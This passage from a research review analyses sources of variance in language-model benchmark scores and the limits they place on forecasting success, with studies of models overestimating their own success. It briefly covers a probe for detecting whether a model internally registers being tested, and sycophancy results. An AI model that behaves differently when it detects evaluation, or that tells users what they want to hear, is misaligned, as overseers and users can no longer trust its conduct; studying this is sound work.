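Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so its variance was less than a quarter as large. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, or 3% in variance. The same items are evidently hard for similar models, and when one model solves an item that the other fails, the difference is usually due to chance.

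The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but their total hardly changed. Lowering the temperature made each model more consistent but did little to make comparisons on a single set of items more precise.

Wang also found that a simple formula predicts the total well on most benchmarks. It assumes that success rates across items follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average score. This implies that exactly half of the variance of a single score is run noise. This share is only a rough guide for any one model, because Wang fitted the curve to groups of models with similar scores and so counted differences between those models as noise. Stronger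 models also almost always solved or almost always failed more of the items, so they had less run noise than the formula implies. The formula fits poorly when models are close to guessing on a multiple-choice test.

Run noise can be just as large when evaluators compare ways of setting up an agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents four long scientific problems, such as using images to estimate how far away galaxies are. The agent had to find a suitable specialist model and work out how to use it. The study ran each of 432 configurations five times on each problem. The configurations differed in model size, time limit, instructions and use of reasoning.

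On the three problems where the specialist model was better than the agent's own, about 54% of the score variance among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration, and the other 46% came from the choice of configuration. Including completed runs that did little better than a trivial answer raises the share from repetition to about 61%. More than half of the completed runs on the galaxy problem failed to clearly beat a trivial answer, compared with 0.5% on a problem about classifying DNA sequences. The variance shares depend on how different the configurations are, and three problems are too few to show what is typical.

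### Wording

Messing provides the fullest breakdown for accuracy. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) answered 200 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Each model answered every item eight times for each combination of five wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 72,000 answers.

| Component | Share of single-score variance |
|---|---|
| Item, within a subject category | 43.4% |
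| Model × item | 20.6% |
| Run | 19.8% |
| Item × wording | 7.6% |
| Item, between subject categories | 6.2% |
| Model × wording | 1.5% |
| Wording | 0.5% |
| Model | 0.5% |

The three models were about equally good overall, so differences between them make up almost none of the variance, and a leaderboard could barely separate them. Much more of the variance is useful for forecasting which items a given model will solve, because the item and model × item components total 70%.

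In this table, the wording and model × wording components make up only 2% of the variance of a single answer, but they make up about 80% of the error variance in a model's overall score on 200 items, because a test that uses one wording does not average them out. They raise the score's standard error from 2.7 points to 6.0.

Much of that error probably comes from the faulty wording mentioned earlier, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Messing found 70% when that wording's cut-off responses were scored as wrong, and 2.7% without them. The table implies 80%, which is much closer to the first figure, so it probably includes that wording. Wording probably has little effect on MMLU scores when every version properly asks for a letter.

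Messing then simulated how best to use a fixed budget on the same 200 items. The first strategy used one wording and ran every item three times, so two-thirds of the budget went to repeats that added little. The second used one wording and one run, and stopped improving once it had used all 200 items. The third used the estimated components to divide the budget between items, wordings and runs. It added items first and then wordings, which roughly halved the typical error compared with the single-wording strategies on the same budget. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value at least 98% of the time, compared with 91–93% for the other two. If the faulty wording was in the pool, part of this gain comes from avoiding the risk of choosing it as the only wording.

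Wording can matter far more when the measurement isn't accuracy. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a method for detecting whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. Researchers average the model's internal activations over prompts that announce an evaluation, and separately over prompts that resemble ordinary use. The difference between the two averages is a direction, called a probe. The model's score is how well the probe separates new examples of testing from examples of ordinary use.

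Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and tested all 36 pairs on four sizes of Qwen2.5. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The model × wording component was 13.4 times as large as the model × item component. With one pair of wordings, Eρ² was 0.018. Adding unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas adding unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

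The correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. With only four models, extreme correlations can arise by chance. But each pair's trend was largely the same when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the items, so the wordings seem to determine the trend.

These scores describe an internal signal and don't measure whether the model answers correctly. In the MMLU test, a new wording changes how the model processes a question, while here it changes the instrument used to measure the signal. Noël's results are a reason for caution when forecasting success from a model's activations, but they are not evidence that success itself depends so heavily on wording.

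### Judges

When a model grades the answers, the grader becomes another facet. Messing tested this with 141 responses that four models had given to prompts about hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. Three other models judged whether each response was safe, using five wordings of the grading instructions, three temperatures and eight runs. An *item* here is a finished response, so the variance doesn't include differences between repeated answers to the same prompt.

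The item × judge interaction was the largest component, at 43.9%. Run noise was 28%, differences between items were 18%, and instruction wording and temperature were each below 5%. The judges called about 94% of responses safe, and most of the disagreement concerned a small group of borderline cases. Leaving out any one judge kept the interaction between 33% and 45%, so no single judge explains it. Weak judges don't explain it either, since the interaction rose to 60.6% in a separate check with three leading proprietary models.

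Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the overall safety rate by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost.

The item × judge interaction's share of the variance depends heavily on the scale. In a comparison that left out the average differences between judges and between temperatures, it was 44.2% on the probability scale and 87.0% on the log-odds scale. The gap is wide because the judges called nearly all responses safe, and log-odds magnify small differences near 100%. Run noise's share was 28.5% on the probability scale but only 1.8% on the log-odds scale, because the log-odds model gives it a fixed size. The interaction is the largest component on both scales, but neither percentage is likely to apply to a benchmark where half of the responses are unsafe.

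This matters for success forecasts because many agent benchmarks, including the version of GAIA that Mustahsan and colleagues ran, use a model to decide whether an answer is right. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how good an answer will be may not know how a particular judge will mark it.

### Items and tasks

In the MMLU results, items within a subject category differed about seven times as much as the categories did. Knowing that a question is about science therefore helps much less in predicting a model's chance of success than knowing which question it is. But whole benchmarks differ more than MMLU's categories, which share one format and one kind of content.

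In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models gave non-sycophantic answers to only about a third of the sycophancy items, by far the lowest score of the four.

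The low Eρ² of 0.25 in that study seems to be mainly due to the model × benchmark interaction, which can change how models rank, whereas the average difference between benchmarks cannot. Eρ² is projected to rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, which would reduce the error variance from about 3.0 times the signal variance to about 0.96 times. The error would therefore fall to roughly a third as the number of benchmarks triples, as expected if most of it came from that interaction. This evidence is only suggestive because the original estimate is so uncertain.

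Some scaffold effects are also large, despite the 0.5% figure for scaffolds overall. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and combines the answers. On the sycophancy items, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These changes almost cancel in an average, but a forecast of how either model would behave in that scaffold would be badly wrong if it were based on the model's results without a scaffold.

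*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger sample of models, using more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. It split the variance of benchmark scores by benchmark, by the contributor who submitted the model, by the model's architecture and by how its makers had tuned it for use. Benchmarks accounted for by far the most variance, followed by contributors at about 9%, then architecture, then tuning.

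A submitter's name is more informative than a model's architecture, but Hardy and colleagues caution that the name stands for many things at once, including training methods, documentation and whether the model was later withdrawn. In another version of the analysis, the share was 12%, though the statistical fit was poor. Many entries are also modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries contain less information than 4,000 independent models would.

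The answers to individual items fit well with a general ability that helps on every benchmark, plus a separate ability for each one. A model's overall record should therefore help to predict its success on a new task, but not as well as its record on that task. Model size is similarly limited as a predictor. Its benefit varied so much between benchmarks and kinds of model that Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of only 0.53 for the relationship between size and ordinary benchmark scores. The analysis did not vary seeds or wordings, so it can't show how much they contribute.

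### Why the studies disagree about wording

Estimates disagree partly because they count different things. On MMLU, wording contributes 0.5% of the variance in scores if only its average effect is counted, and 9.6% if its interactions are included. It contributes about 80% of the error in an overall score measured with one wording. Noël's result is also mainly an interaction, since the models' ranking changes with the wording. The right figure depends on the use. Someone forecasting one model's success on one item should include every interaction with wording, because each can change that item's success rate.

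The range of wordings tested matters at least as much. Messing used the benchmark's original instruction and rephrasings by Claude Opus 4.6, and describes the estimates as lower bounds because people would probably write more varied prompts. Messing cites studies that found much larger effects with more varied changes. Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points, and Romanou and colleagues found that changes that preserved the meaning accounted for up to half of the variance in performance.

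Some changes to a prompt add information as well as changing the wording. Wiedmann and colleagues varied what they told the agent, from nothing beyond the problem itself to a full recipe for solving it. Across the three problems, this moved the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations of repeated runs, while changing model size moved it by 0.2 to 1.3. Varying how firmly they told the agent to check its answer moved the score by only about 0.1. A study that lets the content of its prompts vary will therefore tend to report a large wording effect, even if pure rephrasing does little. The order of importance can also differ between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than the information.

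Answer format is another likely reason. An open question leaves more room for wording to change the model's answer than a multiple-choice question, which offers the same few options however it is phrased. In a study by Haase and colleagues that Messing cites, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance on creative tasks. Format can also affect scores directly. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, replacing multiple choice with open questions on otherwise identical items raised the sycophancy benchmark's safety score by 19.6 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 9.2 points. The scoring method changed along with the format, so some of these differences may come from the scoring rather than the models' behavior.

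Not every result fits this explanation. Messing had judges assess the political leaning of the same responses both by rating each from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. Differences between items fell from 72% of the variance with ratings to 13% with comparisons, and disagreement between judges grew, but the item × wording interaction stayed below 4% in both formats.

Model strength probably also matters, because wording can't change the score much on an item that a model almost always solves or almost always fails. Wording would then matter most for models that solve many items only some of the time. There is little direct evidence for this. The wording effects on MMLU were small for two of the three models, but all three had similar overall scores, so their strength can't explain the difference. A proper test would give the same wordings to weak and strong models and compare the variance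 components.

The table lists the main estimates. Percentages are shares of the variance of a single score unless otherwise noted. They come from different sets of models and conditions, so they should not be added together.

| Facet | Measured size | Setting | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points in the overall score; 23–31% and 33–44% of single-score variance for two agents | 500 coding items (Bjarnason and colleagues) | Ten runs per combination, so a true standard deviation could be 30% lower or 80% higher |
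| Seed | 23–70% | GAIA, two models with web search (Mustahsan and colleagues) | The 70% comes from 26 items; includes grading noise |
| Seed | About 54% of variance across configurations | Three long scientific problems (Wiedmann and colleagues) | Rises to 61% with all completed runs |
| Seed | 19.8% | MMLU (Messing) | 200 items and three models |
| Wording | 0.5% alone, 9.6% with interactions | MMLU (Messing) | Five wordings, probably including a faulty one; the true wording component could be 0.4 to 8 times the estimate |
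| Wording | Model × wording is 13.4 times model × item | Probe scores, not accuracy (Noël) | Four models; deliberately varied wordings |
| Judge | 43.9% for item × judge | Safety grading (Messing) | 33–45% with one judge left out; 87% in log-odds |
| Item | 49.6%, plus 20.6% for model × item | MMLU (Messing) | Three models of similar ability |
| Task | 15.1% for benchmark, 0.5% for scaffold | Four safety benchmarks (*Safety Under Scaffolding*) | Eρ² of 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88 |
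| Task | Benchmark is the largest source; contributor is about 9% of score variance | Six benchmarks, over 4,000 models (Hardy and colleagues) | Contributor is 12% in another fit; many models are related |

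## How does score variance limit what a forecast can achieve?

Differences in item difficulty help predict which items a model will solve, although they are only background variation when ranking models. The remaining variance comes from wording and luck, and it limits how well any forecast can score, even if the forecaster knows exactly how often the model solves each item.

### Splitting a forecast's error

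Take a single model. Let pᵢ be its success rate on item i, averaged over wordings and runs, and let p_iw be its success rate on that item in wording w. The forecast is f, and the outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The gap between outcome and forecast is then

y − f = (y − p_iw) + (p_iw − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − f)

The terms on the right are the luck of the run, the effect of the wording and the forecaster's error about the item. Squaring both sides and averaging gives the expected Brier score. If the forecast is unrelated to the luck of the run and the choice of wording, the products of different terms average to zero, leaving

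Expected Brier score = E(f − pᵢ)² + E(p_iw − pᵢ)² + E[p_iw(1 − p_iw)]

Here E means the average over items, wordings and runs. Only E(f − pᵢ)² depends on the forecaster. The other two terms are the wording variance and the average run noise.

The forecaster's own error has several causes. A model may give a different forecast each time someone asks, so let gᵢ be its average forecast for item i over many requests. Then

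E(f − pᵢ)² = (ḡ − p̄)² + Var(gᵢ − pᵢ) + E(f − gᵢ)²

where ḡ and p̄ are averages over all items. The squared difference between them is the *bias*, which is general overconfidence or underconfidence. Var(gᵢ − pᵢ) is the *mismatch*, which is large when the forecaster misjudges which items are hard. E(f − gᵢ)² is the *instability* of the forecasts themselves.

In an invented example, a model with an average success rate of 0.6 has an item variance of 0.12, a wording variance within items of 0.02 and run noise of 0.10, which add up to a total variance of 0.24. The table compares a perfect forecaster, who states pᵢ for every item, with one who always says 0.6 and one who is overconfident but partly informed.

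| Source of error | Perfect forecaster | 0.6 for every item | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (squared) | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Instability | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Wording | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Run noise | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.210 |

The overconfident forecaster's score of 0.210 is 0.030 better than the constant forecast's 0.240. No forecaster could get below 0.120, so this is a quarter of the possible improvement.

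Two forecasters can have similar total error but make different kinds of errors. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, rewarding each copy with a different scoring rule. They split the forecasting error into bias, information and noise, which roughly correspond to bias, mismatch and instability in this report. Copies with similar Brier scores had different mixtures of the three. For example, the copies trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores had Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653, but the first was better at ranking events and the second was better calibrated. Turtel and colleagues could not observe how much of the remaining error was luck, because an event such as an election happens only once, but evaluators of language models can measure this by running the model again.

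The split also shows which errors an evaluator can fix after collecting the forecasts. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves that recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with a corrected one, can remove only miscalibration and can't add information about the items that the forecasts lacked. Subtracting 0.10 from each of the overconfident forecasts would lower the score from 0.210 to 0.200. The best straight-line correction, which also pulls the forecasts towards their average, would lower it to 0.195. Getting much closer to 0.120 would require knowing more about which items are hard.

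Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also point out that how much error is "irreducible" depends on what the forecaster knows. The irreducible error is 0.120 for a forecaster who knows the item but not its wording, and 0.100 for one who also knows the wording and its effect.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the forecast contains no information about chance variation in the run being scored. A self-forecast violates this assumption if the model has already worked out an answer in hidden reasoning. An evaluator violates it by using the same runs to make a forecast and to score it. If the evaluator runs each item once and uses the result, 0 or 1, as the forecast, the Brier score on that run is a perfect 0. On a new run with the same wording, the score is twice the run noise, or 0.20, well above a perfect forecaster's score. A score below the theoretical minimum is therefore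 more likely to come from leaked results than from unusually good forecasting.

The forecast must also be unrelated to the choice of wording. Breaking this condition is harmless when the forecaster sees the exact prompt and correctly judges its effect, because some of the wording variance then becomes predictable. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) studied a similar case by showing language models the same problem with different subsets of the relevant facts and recording the models' confidence before they answered. On questions that required a chain of three facts, the models succeeded 6% of the time when the last fact was missing. Their confidence was 0.71 before special training and 0.16 after it.

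Li and colleagues split the squared error into between-problem and within-problem parts. A forecaster who always states a problem's average success rate is perfectly calibrated but misses every change the evidence causes. The same is true of a forecaster who ignores the effect of wording. If a wording makes a model more confident but less successful, the products in the derivation no longer cancel, and the Brier score is higher than the formula gives.

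Finally, averaging over repeated runs reduces noise as expected only if the runs are independent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) checked this with logs from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Success rates barely changed between sessions at fixed settings. Sharing a session added a correlation of only about 0.0007 between runs, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. For a problem that the model solves half the time, this is a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points between sessions.

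Scores from a commercial service may be less steady. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months, without changing the model version, settings or prompt. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and together moved the average score by up to 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cycles would account for only about 2% of the variance of a single answer, because averaging removed most of the run noise. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as a possible cause but did not measure it. The result comes from one problem and one service, but it is a good reason to spread repeated runs over several days.

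### The noise floor

The perfect forecaster's score of 0.120 is the *noise floor*. It is the sum of the wording variance and the run noise, and a forecaster can't reduce either by learning more about the items. If every run uses the same known wording, the floor is the run noise alone.

Two runs per item are enough to estimate the run noise. Their results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the run noise is half the share of items on which they differ. If two runs of a coding agent give different results on 20% of bugs, the floor for that wording is 0.10.

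Averaging the outcomes lowers the floor. If an evaluator scores forecasts against the success rate in K runs of the same prompt, the floor is the average of p(1 − p)/K. Substituting the observed rate p̂ for p tends to underestimate the floor slightly, so Li and colleagues estimate it with p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1).

They calculated it for their own test, which used ten answers for each combination of problem and evidence. They had trained each forecasting model to predict its own success rate. All scores in the table are averages over four models.

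| Dataset | Noise floor | Trained forecasters' score |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (diagnosis from hospital records) | 0.003 | 0.092 |
| MedQA (diagnosis from exam cases) | 0.008 | 0.111 |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 0.007 | 0.097 |

Measured against a ten-answer success rate, the scores are more than 13 times the floor, so almost all of the remaining error is due to the forecasters. The floor for a single answer is ten times higher, at roughly 0.03, 0.08 and 0.07, so the same forecasts would score about 0.12, 0.18 and 0.16 against single answers. On MedQA and MuSiQue, over 40% of that error would be due to chance. Anyone comparing Brier scores from two studies should first check how many runs each outcome represents.

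### The ceiling on correlation

Noise in the outcomes also weakens their correlation with forecasts. If the forecast is unrelated to wording and luck, its covariance with the outcome is the same as its covariance with pᵢ, but the outcome has more variance. It follows that

Correlation with outcomes = correlation with success rates × √(item variance / total outcome variance)

A forecast's correlation with the true success rates can't exceed 1, so its correlation with observed scores can't exceed the square root of the share of score variance that comes from differences in success rates between items. In the example, this limit is √(0.12/0.24) = 0.71 for single runs. If the overconfident forecaster's correlation with the true success rates were 0.61, an evaluator with one run per item would observe only 0.61 × 0.71 = 0.43, and could conclude that the forecasts were much worse than they are.

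Repeated runs raise the ceiling on what a forecast can achieve, but the gain levels off if they all use the same wording. The table assumes that each item has its own randomly chosen wordings.

| Outcome for each item | Noise floor | Correlation ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.120 | 0.71 |
| 20 runs in one wording | 0.025 | 0.91 |
| Five runs in each of four wordings | 0.010 | 0.96 |
| One run in each of 20 wordings | 0.006 | 0.98 |

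With 20 runs of one wording, run noise contributes 0.005 to the floor, while wording still contributes 0.020. Unlimited runs of that wording would raise the ceiling only from 0.91 to 0.93.

Real benchmarks have similar ceilings. Bay and Yearick analysed logs in which two Llama 3 models attempted grade-school (GSM8K) and competition (MATH) mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. They found that differences between items made up 41% to 61% of the variance of a single outcome. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their success rates and variance shares.

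| Model and benchmark | Success rate | Variance between items | Best constant forecast (Brier) | Noise floor | Correlation ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77% | 47% | 0.177 | 0.094 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 93% | 41% | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 27% | 48% | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 48% | 61% | 0.250 | 0.097 | 0.78 |

Forecasting 93% for every GSM8K problem gives a Brier score of 0.065 for the larger model, while forecasting the same model's exact success rate on each MATH problem gives 0.097. The constant forecast scores better, despite using no information about individual problems, because nearly all GSM8K outcomes are successes. Ranking forecasters by Brier score therefore makes little sense when they forecast different benchmarks or models.

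The ceiling on a forecast's correlation with results can be lower for agents. Run noise was 70% of the variance for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA items, so no advance forecast could correlate with single-run results above about 0.55. For DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified, the earlier bounds on run noise imply a ceiling between 0.75 and 0.82.

### The ceiling on AUROC

Even a perfect forecaster makes ranking errors, because a model sometimes fails an easy item and solves a hard one. Suppose two items have success rates a and b, with a higher than b. The model solves only the easier item with probability a(1 − b) and only the harder one with probability b(1 − a). A perfect forecaster ranks the easier item higher, so its ranking is correct in the first case and wrong in the second.

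The two chances differ by a − b. Averaged over random pairs of items, they add up to 2m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

½ + D / [4m(1 − m)]

where D is the average gap between the success rates of two randomly chosen items.

The AUROC ceiling depends on the shape of the difficulty distribution as well as its variance. If success rates in the example follow a beta distribution, the ceiling is 0.91. If instead a quarter of the items are impossible and the model solves each of the others 80% of the time, the average success rate is still 0.6 and the item variance still 0.12, so the noise floor and correlation ceiling don't change. But the AUROC ceiling falls to 0.81, because nobody can predict which of the solvable items the model will fail.

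If the evaluator still classifies each run as a success or failure, repeated runs make the AUROC estimate more precise but do not raise the highest AUROC a forecast can achieve. To remove run noise from the ranking, the evaluator would have to compare forecasts with each item's success rate instead.

A narrow range of difficulty lowers the best achievable AUROC much further. Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, derived a formula for this limit when medical risks are spread evenly over a range, and it also applies to success rates. If a model's success rates are spread evenly from 20% to 100%, a forecaster who knows every rate exactly has an AUROC of 0.78. If the rates run only from 50% to 70%, with the same average of 60%, that forecaster's AUROC is 0.57.

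Stern also gives a rule of thumb that a perfectly calibrated forecaster's AUROC is about ½ + 0.28 × SD/[m(1 − m)], where m is the mean of the risks and SD is their standard deviation. It works well up to an AUROC of about 0.75. Above that, the true AUROC for beta-distributed risks gradually falls below the rule's estimate.

van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating 100,000 people whose risks were known exactly. AUROC was 0.93 when most risks were close to 0 or 1, but only 0.67 when they followed a bell curve around 0.5. Halving the range of risks around 0.5 lowered these values to 0.72 and 0.58. Calibration remained perfect throughout.

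When benchmark designers remove the easiest and hardest items, the AUROC of a model's self-forecasts can fall sharply, even if its forecasts and accuracy on each remaining item stay the same. Forecasts with an AUROC of 0.57 are nearly useless for choosing between these items, but the low score doesn't show that the model lacks self-knowledge. To judge that, an evaluator should compare the AUROC with its ceiling or test the model on a wider range of items.

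Lucky guesses also limit forecasts on multiple-choice tests. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) calculates the highest possible AUROC for a model that either answers an item reliably or guesses at random. Gemma-3-12B correctly answered 38.6% of the usable GPQA-Diamond items, which have four options each. Under these assumptions, it could reliably answer 18.1% of the items, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, which puts the AUROC ceiling at 0.735. Measuring confidence by how often eight answers to the same item agreed gave an AUROC of 0.605, which is mediocre but better than it would be if an AUROC of 1 were achievable.

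Forecasts for all 16 combinations of model and benchmark that Althoubi tested fell below their ceilings. The ceiling isn't a strict limit, though, because models don't guess evenly among the options. If they did, two wrong answers to the same GPQA-Diamond item would match a third of the time, but in the Qwen3 models that Althoubi examined most closely, they matched 61% to 77% of the time. A model that reliably chooses the same wrong option has a success rate near zero on that item, well below the 25% expected from even guessing, so a forecaster who recognised such items could exceed the calculated ceiling.

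### Forecasting a benchmark average

A developer may only need to know what share of items a model will solve. Misjudging individual items then matters less, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Averaging over more items does not remove bias, so the overconfident forecaster's average is 10 points too high whether the benchmark has 200 items or 20,000.

The wording effect also needs splitting. Part of it is specific to each item, and part is common to all items that use the same template. With one template and one run on each of n newly drawn items, the expected squared error of a forecast F is

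(F − μ)² + σ²(shared wording) + [σ²(item) + σ²(item-specific wording) + σ²(run)] / n

where μ is the model's average success rate over all such items and wordings. Adding items reduces only the part in square brackets.

Suppose 0.003 of the example's wording variance is shared and 0.017 is specific to items. Even a forecaster who knows μ exactly would have these typical errors, measured as the square root of the expected squared error.

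| Test | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 200 items, one wording | 6.5 points |
| 1,000 items, one wording | 5.7 points |
| Unlimited items, one wording | 5.5 points |
| 200 items, 40 in each of five wordings | 4.2 points |

The usual standard error for 1,000 items would be about 1.5 points, because it leaves out uncertainty about the template. By that measure, a forecast that missed by 5 points would look clearly wrong, although even a perfectly informed forecaster would often miss by that much. If the forecaster knows the template and its effect, the shared error from the template disappears, and the typical error for 200 items falls to 3.4 points.

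Repeating runs on the same items also has limited value for forecasting generalized accuracy, which concerns new items of the same kind. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item, Bay and Yearick show that n runs are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent runs, which can't exceed 1/ρ. On GSM8K and MATH, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 runs of each problem were equivalent to only about two independent runs. Extra runs remain useful for forecasting benchmark accuracy.

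A change in the service on the day of the test could shift the scores of many items together, as a shared wording can. Tschisgale and Wulff found cycles with a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. If every item rose and fell together, a benchmark completed in one short session would have an extra error of that size, however many items it contained. Their study used only one problem, so it can't show whether items move together.

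## How well do models forecast their own success?

Models usually overestimate their chance of success, often by more than 20 percentage points. They tend to give higher forecasts to items they will solve than to items they will fail, but in many tests this ranking is only slightly better than chance, and most estimates are imprecise.

Most of the evidence comes from four studies in which models estimated their chance of success before attempting the work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues used the newest model of the four, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, and by far the hardest items. They had it list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model had to choose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. It then stated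 a probability for each and spent about three weeks trying to prove or disprove them.

| Study | Models | Items | What the model saw before its first forecast | Forecasts per item | Runs per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, single-step | Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,140 short Python problems (BigCodeBench) | The problem | 1 | 1 |
| Barkan and colleagues, multi-step | Ten OpenAI and Claude models, counting reasoning settings separately | 499 software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | The problem and the result of one action | 1 after every action | 1 |
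| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 harder software problems (SWE-bench Pro) | The problem and the code | 1 at each stage | 1 |
| *Blind Spots* | Qwen3.5-9B, Tmax-9B, GLM-5.2 | 100 command-line problems (TBLite) and 89 harder ones (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | The instructions only | 5, averaged | Up to 32 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 100 conjectures, 87 after exclusions | Its own list of conjectures | 1 | One long campaign |

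The first two studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their results describe earlier generations. The other two tested models from 2026, but two of the three models in *Blind Spots* are small ones designed to run on a personal computer.

### The size of the overconfidence

Every model in the four studies was overconfident on average. In the single-step experiment, Barkan and colleagues warned the models that failing after a positive prediction would be "a very costly mistake", but all of them still overestimated their success.

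The next table covers the other three studies, with TBLite as the command-line benchmark. "Bias removed" is the Brier score after subtracting the model's average overconfidence from every forecast. "Base rate" is the score from always forecasting the model's actual success rate.

| Model | Items | Success rate | Average forecast | Brier score | Bias removed | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
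| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line | 42% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Tmax-9B | Command line | 55% | 77% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GLM-5.2 | Command line | 73% | 86% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software | 35% | 70% | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software | 22% | 99% | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software | 27% | 64% | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Conjectures | 10% | 62% | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

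All seven models' forecasts had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of the base rate, which is how often the model succeeded on such items. Removing the bias closes most of the gap, but every model's score is still within about 0.02 of the base rate's, so even the corrected forecasts added little information about individual items.

Chance can't explain overconfidence this large. A success rate measured from 100 single runs has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the smallest gap on the software problems was 35 points. For the conjectures, the model's 87 forecasts implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Khaitan and colleagues give a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5% for that success rate.

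Differences in overconfidence between models can be misleading because they often reflect differences in ability. The three models in *Blind Spots* had average forecasts within 9 points of each other on TBLite, but their success rates differed by 31 points. On one problem about a web service, Qwen3.5-9B was more overconfident than GLM-5.2 only because it was worse at solving the problem. Both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 runs, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32.

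How Khaitan and colleagues chose the conjectures probably made the overconfidence look larger. Even if a forecaster's errors averaged zero over every open conjecture in the field, a list of those with forecasts above 50% would include many that it had overrated and leave out many that it had underrated. The 51-point gap therefore applies when a model picks its own research problems, and it would probably be smaller if someone else picked them.

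The result also depends on how success is defined. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues had models choose, before answering, whether to solve an item or pass it to a stronger system. They counted a mathematics item as solvable if the model got it right in at least one of five runs. An item that a model solves in 30% of runs would meet that standard 83% of the time, so choosing to solve it would usually count as the right decision. A forecast of 83% for a single run of that item would be 53 percentage points too high. Even by this generous standard, prompting alone did not produce reliable choices, and prompted models often chose to solve nearly every item. The models included members of the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families.

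### Whether newer models are less overconfident

The evidence is mixed on whether newer and stronger models forecast their own success better. In Barkan and colleagues' single-step experiment, overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the Llama and GPT families had no such trend. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents for their confidence at several points as they worked on 300 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than a model with 32 billion parameters, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125).

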